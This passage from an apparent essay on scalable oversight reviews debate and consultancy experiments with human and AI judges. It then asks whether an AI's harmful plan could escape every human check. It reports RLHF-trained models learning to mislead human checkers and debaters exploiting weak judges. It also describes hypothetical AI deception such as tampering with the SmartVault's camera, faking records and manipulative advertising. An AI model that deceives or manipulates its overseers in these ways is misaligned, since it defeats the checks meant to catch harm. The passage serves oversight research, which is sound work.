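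Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. AI models served as the debaters and advisers, and both humans and AI models served as judges.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Michael and colleagues | about 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
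| AI models, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the whole story got 89% of such questions right. Khan and colleagues' human judges nearly matched that without seeing the story. However, the researchers had selected especially clear questions, on which readers would probably do better than 89%.

Debate helps in these experiments partly because one side can quote the line the other has left out. In about half of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. When judges of human debates chose wrongly, the honest debater had often missed a useful argument or quotation, so debate should work better with more skilful debaters. Skill may also explain why Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing.

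Some of the benefit of debate may come simply from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports how accurately an AI model judged debates between models trained to win them. On hard questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate, 62.0% after hearing two advisers argue separately for opposite answers, and 56.7% after hearing one adviser. On easy questions, two separate advisers did almost exactly as well as a debate.

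These results support the time view for a judge who has all the concepts she needs. A quotation from a story is an ideal last step for a debate because she can understand it at once and knows it is genuine.

### Judges without the expertise

GPQA, an exam of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives some idea of how large a gap in expertise can be. David Rein and colleagues designed it so that a search engine wouldn't help much. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with full web access. Guessing would score 25%. Experts in the question's field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they identified afterwards.

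The non-experts therefore beat guessing by 9 points and the experts beat it by 40. Even with half an hour and access to nearly every textbook explanation, the non-experts closed less than a quarter of the gap between guessing and the experts' score. Missing concepts are a natural explanation, but some questions may have needed a long calculation or an obscure fact instead. The exam measures how far the non-experts fell short, but it doesn't test whether AI would have helped, because they weren't given any.

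Bowman and colleagues tested AI help with specialist exam questions in the second of their two tasks. Four people got 57% of the questions right alone and 75% with the model's help. The model by itself got 57% when asked directly and 66% at its best. This could mean that the participants learned to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

But people could have scored that well without judging any of the model's answers. With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%. If she instead accepts the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions too, she will score 43% + (57% × 57%), or about 75%. This estimate is probably a little high, because questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models. Still, much of the gain could come from combining what the person and the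 model each know.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found some evidence for this explanation. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly than those who asked once or not at all. Longer conversations may have been about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that people were deferring to the model. But if they were, the benefit would shrink as models learned what only people now know.

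Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three questions out of four.

The first experiment had 192 participants. Their accuracy was about 56% at the start, only slightly better than guessing between two answers, and rose to 71% after they questioned the AI. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions the AI had got wrong.

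In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful, so better suggestions might have helped.

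Ten other people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Some non-experts could evidently find and use the information on their own, and the AI's help didn't give the others the same ability.

Even these questions didn't always require a new concept. One asked which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. They differed in a single word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other, so a dictionary would show which was right. A question about surgery could require much more, but the overall scores combine both kinds of question.

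In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on tasks including reading comprehension, mathematics and coding. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the adviser was wrong half the time. But as Carro, Mester and colleagues point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone unless the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see.

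Kenton and colleagues also tried a fairer comparison, *open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. Debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy, because it made judges more accurate when the stronger AI was wrong but less accurate when it was right. If an AI is right 75% of the time, and debate lets judges catch an additional 30% of its mistakes but makes them reject an additional 10% of its correct answers, their overall accuracy stays the same. Debate could still be better for safety, because accepting a dangerous plan may do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

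Carro and colleagues' own experiments, published in October 2026, involved 507 people and used much stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

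Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who talked to a single adviser. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing on two-way questions. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that size, chance alone would produce a difference of at least nine points in the final scores about a quarter of the time. The experiment is encouraging for debate, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still a poor safeguard.

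Combining several judges' verdicts by vote worked better, and the result was correct 65.3% of the time when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Having the judges discuss the debate before deciding did not help.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges given the same material. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance) and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. A developer who replaces human judges with AI ones to save money can't assume that debate will still help.

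Many of the judges in Carro and colleagues' study seem to have lacked facts. In one example, a person who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed chooses the wrong account of 1970s American aviation policy. A debater can correct the belief about aircraft in one sentence.

### When help makes the judge worse

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training can unintentionally make an AI more misleading. People had three to ten minutes to check a model's answers about a story or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was no better at these tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often.

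With enough time, those people could have read the story or tested the program, so they failed for lack of time. But the training doesn't depend on why the judge is mistaken. If she approves a wrong answer because she lacks a concept, the AI gets the same reward, and giving her more time to check won't correct her mistake.

Khan and colleagues saw a similar effect without further training. They had an AI adviser write several versions of each argument and used another model, which hadn't read the story, to pick the most persuasive. When there were more versions to choose from, selection helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and the AI judge became less accurate. In debates, the same selection made the judge more accurate because it helped the honest side more.

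That is a good reason to prefer debate to a single adviser when the judge can check quotations, though debate doesn't remove the problem entirely. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

A judge who knows little about a subject may be especially easy to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. When people had little confidence in their own answers, the models were equally persuasive for both kinds of claim. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Such people were fairly rare, since participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence,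 and 45% of those answers were wrong. The study had no opposing debater, who might have given unsure participants a reason to resist.

Looking up an AI's answer doesn't always help people judge it either. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it online, even when it was wrong and they could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant might confirm a few true statements in the AI's explanation and trust its conclusion more, while missing a mistake elsewhere.

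Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The participants had good reason to trust an AI at first if it was usually right. Online sources may also have been confusing on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so that even an unbiased person would have moved towards the wrong answer. To separate these explanations, researchers could have some people do the same research before they see the AI's answer.

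People's confidence can still be informative, but it can also overstate their accuracy. After Carro and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but they made up only about 28% of the sample. In Bowman and colleagues' test with the exam questions, the combined vote of participants using the model was right only 81% of the time when it reached its maximum confidence of 99%.

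### Why every test needs an expert

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge. So in every experiment above, somebody already had the concepts needed to answer the question, and the AI had probably learned from text that explained them.

Researchers can't avoid this limit by choosing harder questions, because answer keys become less reliable as questions get harder. GPQA's experts got about a third of the questions wrong at first, even in their own fields. When a question goes beyond what experts know, a judge who disagrees with the key might be right.

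An answer key also excludes questions on which good judges disagree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that methods such as debate and amplification assume that one person can judge each small part of a question clearly and correctly. Their example is a researcher who must decide whether an experiment on one AI is relevant to whether a newer AI is scheming. Experts may disagree about this even after splitting the larger question into parts. Splitting it would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

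The theory of debate also leaves open what happens when the judge gets a small, well-defined check wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes guarantees that account for how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in doing it. Researchers can measure both rates on problems with known answers, but they have no way to measure how often a judge makes mistakes when she lacks a concept that everyone else lacks too.

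Researchers could learn more from tests with known answers by comparing three groups of non-experts. The first would judge a debate, the second would judge the same debate with ten times as long to think, and the third would get a lesson on the underlying concept before the debate. If extra time helped as much as the lesson, that would support the view that judges lack time. If only the lesson helped, the debate would have failed to make up for the missing concept. The researchers would also have to ask new questions afterwards, because a judge can pick the right side of a debate without learning anything about the subject.

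Carro and colleagues came closest to this last step. Some of their judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Use in practice

Bodkin and colleagues stated in October 2026 that no frontier company is documented as using such methods in production. The experiments above don't contradict this, because they are all research. Their statement covers only what companies have published, so a company might be using debate without having said so.

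Its accuracy also depends on what counts as an oversight method. In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, and said it was starting to build similar models into the work of the people who rate its models' answers. This kind of help fits the broad definition of scalable oversight, although OpenAI was describing a plan, not a finished system. It is much simpler than debate or amplification, and it addresses the lack of time by pointing reviewers to faults they can understand.

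AI companies also use AI to review AI work with less human involvement. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying the company is at a stage where automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions. They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher as saying that people there have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. This saves people a lot of reading, but if no person decides the disputed points, it isn't debate in the sense the theory requires.

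Outside the companies, a person usually decides whether to accept an answer from one AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that this has the same structure as consultancy, which did worse than debate in most of the experiments with human judges. But the consultants in those experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, which ordinary assistants don't do, so the results exaggerate the danger of relying on an assistant. A developer would need to know whether debate beats relying on an assistant that is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had done better than relying on such an assistant. Carro and colleagues' experiment didn't settle the question, because their adviser also had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned.

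## Whether a harmful outcome could stay hidden from every human check

People can judge an AI's proposal before anyone acts on it, or they can judge the results afterward. The tenth-century householder couldn't judge the blueprint of an air conditioner but would still feel the cold air once the machine was running.

### Judging the result instead of the plan

There is a good case that reviewers would catch perverse outcomes, because people can see what something does without understanding how it works. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists still disagree about exactly how these drugs work. The surgeons could see whether patients slept through operations, and they could count the ones who didn't wake up.

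Counting can even reveal a harm that nobody has the concepts to explain. Suppose the householder's lord puts air conditioners in 1,000 houses chosen at random and leaves another 1,000 as they were. Over the summer, 30 people fall ill in the houses with air conditioners and 10 in the others. If the air conditioners made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The lord now has good reason to stop using them, even though he doesn't know what a refrigerant is.

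People would notice many perverse outcomes by their effects. If an outcome makes people ill, poor or frightened, they can object to it without knowing what caused it. The larger the harm, the more people there are to notice it.

A harm could therefore escape every check only if several conditions held together. People would have to miss it in the plan. They would also have to not notice its effects or have no terms for them, or else someone would have to falsify what they observe. No system that people had reason to trust could report the harm. And if people eventually found out, it would have to be too late to do anything.

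If each of these four conditions held independently for one plan in ten, all four would hold for only one plan in 10,000. But an AI that searches for plans people will like does not choose at random. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which 1% of the SmartVault's possible plans stop the thief and 1% tamper with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The AI looks for plans after which the diamond looks safe, and about half of those involve tampering.

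### What a hidden harm would need

Some plans are easier to check than others. Arbital's entry *strong uncontainability* points out that nobody, however clever, has surprising options in noughts and crosses. It also argues that chemists know their subject well enough to be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, so they could reject a plan that relied on one. Human psychology, however, is complicated and only partly understood, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising. A reviewer might therefore miss much more in a plan for an advertising campaign than in a plan for a chemical plant.

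People who miss the harm in the plan may still see its effects if they look for them. In 2020, Christiano described a company that makes every decision by *A/B test*. It gives some customers one version of a product and the rest another, and keeps whichever does better on something easy to measure. He expected the company to use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose goodwill, its research would stall, and it would struggle to hire and to avoid trouble with regulators.

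The test results could look excellent until the company collapsed. But any of its programmers could have said that the code was a mess, and any of its customers that they were fed up. They had the necessary concepts, but the company didn't ask them. Christiano meant the example as an aid to intuition. He worried that facts people can't check would matter just as much to a business run by superhuman AI, and that owners who relied on what they could check would therefore lose to competitors who didn't. That kind of neglect would stay hidden only if no employee, customer or regulator could recognise that the neglected resource was missing.

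People could also look in the right place and see something false. Christiano and colleagues list several ways a recording of happy people could mislead viewers. The pictures might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a screen. The people might be actors or lifelike machines. They might also be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

All of these deceptions take work. A screen could show anything, and it will show people going about their normal lives only if someone makes sure it does. Each independent check makes deception harder. The SmartVault's owner can install cameras that film one another, visit the vault herself, or have a jeweller examine the stone, and a deceiver would have to be ready for all of these.

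A false record can also leave a statistical trace. Christiano and colleagues suppose that some of the vault's plans include an innocent-looking step, such as repeatedly reading one location in a computer's memory, that helps to corrupt the camera. People would expect the diamond to look safe after about 2% of these plans, but it looks safe after 50%. They could conclude that the step either protects the diamond or helps with tampering. They couldn't tell which from the footage (in the example it is nearly always tampering), but they would know what to investigate. To notice the pattern, they would first have to pick out that step from all the others in the plan and have a record of enough plans that contained it.

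A trustworthy AI could spare them this work by reporting that the diamond was gone, so the theft would stay hidden only if every such AI failed. That is more likely if developers train all their AIs on the same people's verdicts, because the AIs may then learn to repeat the same mistakes. If four AIs report that the diamond is safe and a fifth reports that it isn't, the owner can't tell which is right by studying their reasons. She can still stop the plan whenever one of them reports a problem, if she is willing to accept false alarms.

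One harm from real air conditioners was discovered late. From the 1930s, manufacturers filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safer for people in the room than the gases they replaced. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. For about forty years, people could have checked that their rooms were cool and their families healthy without finding anything wrong. The lord's experiment would also have missed the damage, because it wasn't confined to the houses that had the machine.

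Scientists understood the danger soon enough for governments to phase out the chemicals. But the damage built up over decades, and nature wasn't trying to hide it. Christiano and colleagues mention a complicated factory that AIs might build, in which people can't tell whether the machines are making tiny drones to kill everyone. If they are, people already have the concepts to recognise the harm when the drones come out, but by then they can't prevent it.

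A harm therefore only has to stay hidden until nobody can undo it, which requires much less than staying hidden forever. An unfamiliar method that suddenly causes a familiar harm, such as mass death, seems a more realistic danger than a harm that people could live with indefinitely without noticing.

### Harms that people could describe

When people say that an AI could "in principle" hide a harm from every human check, they may mean that nobody could find it in the time available, that nobody could find it with the concepts people have now, or that nobody could find it whatever they learned. Cryptographic results show that, under widely accepted assumptions, someone can build certain properties into a system that would take an infeasible amount of computation to find. This is a time barrier, because people could understand such a property if someone revealed it.

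When people lack a concept, the problem depends on whether they could still describe the harm in terms they already have. If they could, as with "the diamond is missing" or "these people are actors", an honest reporter like the one ARC wanted for the SmartVault would be enough to reveal it.

Christiano and colleagues limit their research to cases like this, which they call *narrow* elicitation. They want honest answers to questions that already mean something to people, where the right answer would be obvious to anyone who understood what was happening. They don't ask the AI to explain new concepts or to settle what a word means in a borderline case. They accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

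People who check an AI's work want to know why things look normal. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and its owner asks whether this is the chair she sat in a minute ago. The AI may have no concept of a lasting object, but "yes" is still the right answer if nothing unusual has happened. If somebody has swapped the chair for an identical one, the AI would be wrong to tell her that it looks the same because nobody has touched it, even if the thief used principles that she doesn't understand.

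The same test can separate an important secret from a harmless one. Suppose someone asks Bob for a number between one and ten, and he says seven because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the explanation, since people already treat the details of brain chemistry as chance. But suppose someone asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris" because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that stores such facts. People have a definite explanation for this answer, that Bob learned it and is telling the truth. That explanation would be false, and an honest AI shouldn't confirm it.

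People questioning an AI may hold a mistaken theory, such as that flu is caused by miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that there was miasma, because people use the word for a pattern that has something real behind it. If someone had poisoned the guests, they would like it to say that there was no miasma. They admit that such words have fuzzy boundaries, so they wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing failure.

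They think narrow elicitation has a good chance of being enough for safety, because achieving a good future is in some ways like protecting the diamond. If AIs keep people safe and leave them free to learn, people can put off the hard questions about what they ultimately want. The AI also wouldn't need to be right about borderline cases. If it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, and the owner can reject the plan for that reason alone.

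They sketch how this might work for an AI that plans far into the future. A person would judge only the next 24 hours, using honest answers to questions such as whether she would eat and whether anyone would hurt her. She would then choose which of her possible selves tomorrow she most trusted to make the next choice. That version would choose in the same way, and so on, until someone much wiser could judge the distant future. The AI would have to predict these choices well enough to act on them. The scheme also assumes that an AI can keep people safe fairly easily while it pursues complicated plans on their behalf, and that people are content for it to wait while they work out what they want.

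Small errors could still add up over many days. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will become.

Manipulation is a more serious problem for the scheme. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and starts devoting her time to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to her, and if asked for her considered opinion, she will say that everything has turned out well.

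A person could understand the sentence "that advertisement changed what you want, in a way you wouldn't have approved of". But Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow elicitation wouldn't give her this information. It can't distinguish random influences on her life from a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand.

As a remedy, they suggest considering what would have happened if she had seen other advertisements. Before seeing any, she has no preference between them, and in nearly all cases she ends up thinking that a world devoted to paperclips would be bad. The one case in which she thinks otherwise is suspicious, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement persuaded her.

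This remedy would fail if people slowly went mad in any atmosphere except a narrow range close to the one they evolved in. Most possible atmospheres would then give them mad opinions, so the usual outcome would be the wrong one to trust. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favour conditions like those people are adapted to. They call the whole approach their current best guess, and say that the AI may have to answer questions about what might have happened, as well as honestly report what it predicts.

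Of the examples, the advertisement that redirects someone's life five years later comes closest to a harm that people could describe but never detect. Reviewers wouldn't object to the plan, because it is only an advertisement, or to the result, because the person they would ask about it has been changed by it. The advertisement also depends on human psychology, where unknown methods seem especially likely. But the example is imaginary, and producing such an effect predictably would take far more foresight than any marketer has shown.

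### Harms that people could not describe

A perverse outcome is one that people would reject if they understood it. If understanding it takes only learnable concepts, someone could teach people those concepts and ask whether they reject the outcome. But no human could ever understand a closed concept, so it is fair to ask why a harm that can be described only with such a concept should count as a harm.

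In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy because, as a human, he can't give a direct example of something humans could never think of. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve the ants' interests, and writes a series of short memoirs by those humans.

In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals right next to the colonies, and spear them at the last moment. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average the arrangement maximizes their satisfaction. The ants don't understand any of this, and couldn't grasp the concept of an anteater farm even if someone tried to explain it.

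Conitzer says that if the ants did understand, they would consider this worse than having no humans at all. That seems right, because ants already do what they can to avoid being eaten. They don't connect those deaths with the humans who seem to rescue them. An outcome can therefore be harmful by the victims' own standards even when they couldn't understand a full description of it.

Unlike the ants, people in their position could count deaths and compare colonies that had human protectors with colonies that didn't, much as the householder's lord compared houses. But the comparison would work only while some colonies had no protectors and no farms nearby. If the farms were everywhere, every colony would often be attacked and rescued, and the protectors would look indispensable.

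Two other memoirs make harm harder to define. In one, the humans fill laboratories on Mars and use other planets, all to protect ants that stay on Earth. The ants regard the ant hill as sacred, so the humans won't change its structure or move it into space. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might, at some level, have liked to spread to other planets, even if that required slightly different hills. They don't suffer from staying on Earth, but they may have lost an opportunity they can't conceive of.

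In the other memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaning, because ants that could understand the offer would have to be very different from ants. The council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would be the humans' view of what is good for ants, and the ants would have little say in it.

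The same distinction applies to people. They have every reason to call something a harm if it kills people or makes them suffer, even if its cause depends on a closed concept. But if it only deprives them of a good that no human could ever conceive of, human standards may not settle whether they have lost anything. An AI might have a view, but people would have to take it on trust.

The analogy also exaggerates how helpless people would be. Unlike an ant, a person can be told that something bad is happening for reasons she can't understand, and can act on the warning if she trusts whoever gives it. Conitzer considers the possibility that people will always be able to understand AI with a lot of effort and help, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit, since people have made little progress towards an intuitive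 grasp of it in a century. But physicists can use the theory without one, so this is weak evidence that anything important lies beyond human judgement.

### Refusing whatever people don't understand

People could avoid many of these problems by refusing to let an AI do anything they don't understand. Christiano, then at OpenAI, described a drawback of this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can turn it down. If they turn it down, he thought, they would be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

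Conitzer's memoirs suggest that the harm could include deaths. A deadly fungus reaches the ant colonies, and the humans have learned enough about disease to identify it. In one memoir, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They manage to tell the ants where predators are, which doesn't always help the ants escape, but they can't explain infection. In another, the humans are allowed to act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, which slows the fungus. They aren't allowed to use an antifungal treatment, because it is too far beyond what the ants could understand, and many colonies collapse.

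But people may be able to learn the physics behind the accelerator, unlike the ants, which can never learn what a fungus is. If so, they could refuse the design at first, spend ten years studying the argument for it, and then approve it. The delay might still do harm, especially if the AI has proposed a treatment for a disease that is killing people now. How much people would lose by refusing therefore depends on how quickly they can learn and how many useful concepts, if any, they can never learn.

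They could also refuse more selectively. Before either rejecting the air conditioner or putting it in every house in the kingdom, the householder could run it for a summer in an empty building with a few chickens inside. Physicists could build a small version of the accelerator and see whether it did what the AI predicted. Such trials work when they are small, their effects appear quickly and people can undo those effects. They would have missed the damage to the ozone layer, and they wouldn't protect people against an AI that behaved well until the full-sized machine was running.

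Christiano's main worry was that people wouldn't be able to wait. In the same interview, he called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem with AI. If everyone's property were completely secure, people who wanted to go slowly could do so on their own land and ignore everyone else. But he said whoever develops technology faster tends to end up with a larger share of the world's resources. He guessed that without this pressure the problem might still be about a third as large, because most people want nicer things next year.

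Three years later, he and his colleagues at ARC accepted that people could avoid the SmartVault's particular danger by not building AIs that choose plans people can't understand. But they feared that such AIs would be so effective that somebody would build them anyway. This is a good objection to one developer refusing alone, since its rivals could carry on. The objection is weaker if all the leading developers agree to refuse, but each would need a way to check that the others were keeping to the agreement.

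Refusing what they don't understand might not keep people safe, because they can understand every step of a plan and still miss what the steps do together. Conitzer notes that the humans who may only act in ways the ants recognise could still lead the ants towards an anteater, then earn the ants' satisfaction by killing it at the last moment. The ants would not object to being led somewhere or to seeing an anteater die.

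People can also be wrong about whether they understand a plan. Suppose an AI advises the householder to keep warm in winter by sealing every gap in his bedroom and burning charcoal through the night. He thinks he understands the plan because he knows what charcoal is and that draughts make a room cold. But he has never heard of carbon monoxide, which would probably kill him before morning. If he followed a rule of refusing plans he didn't understand, he would refuse the air conditioner and accept the charcoal.
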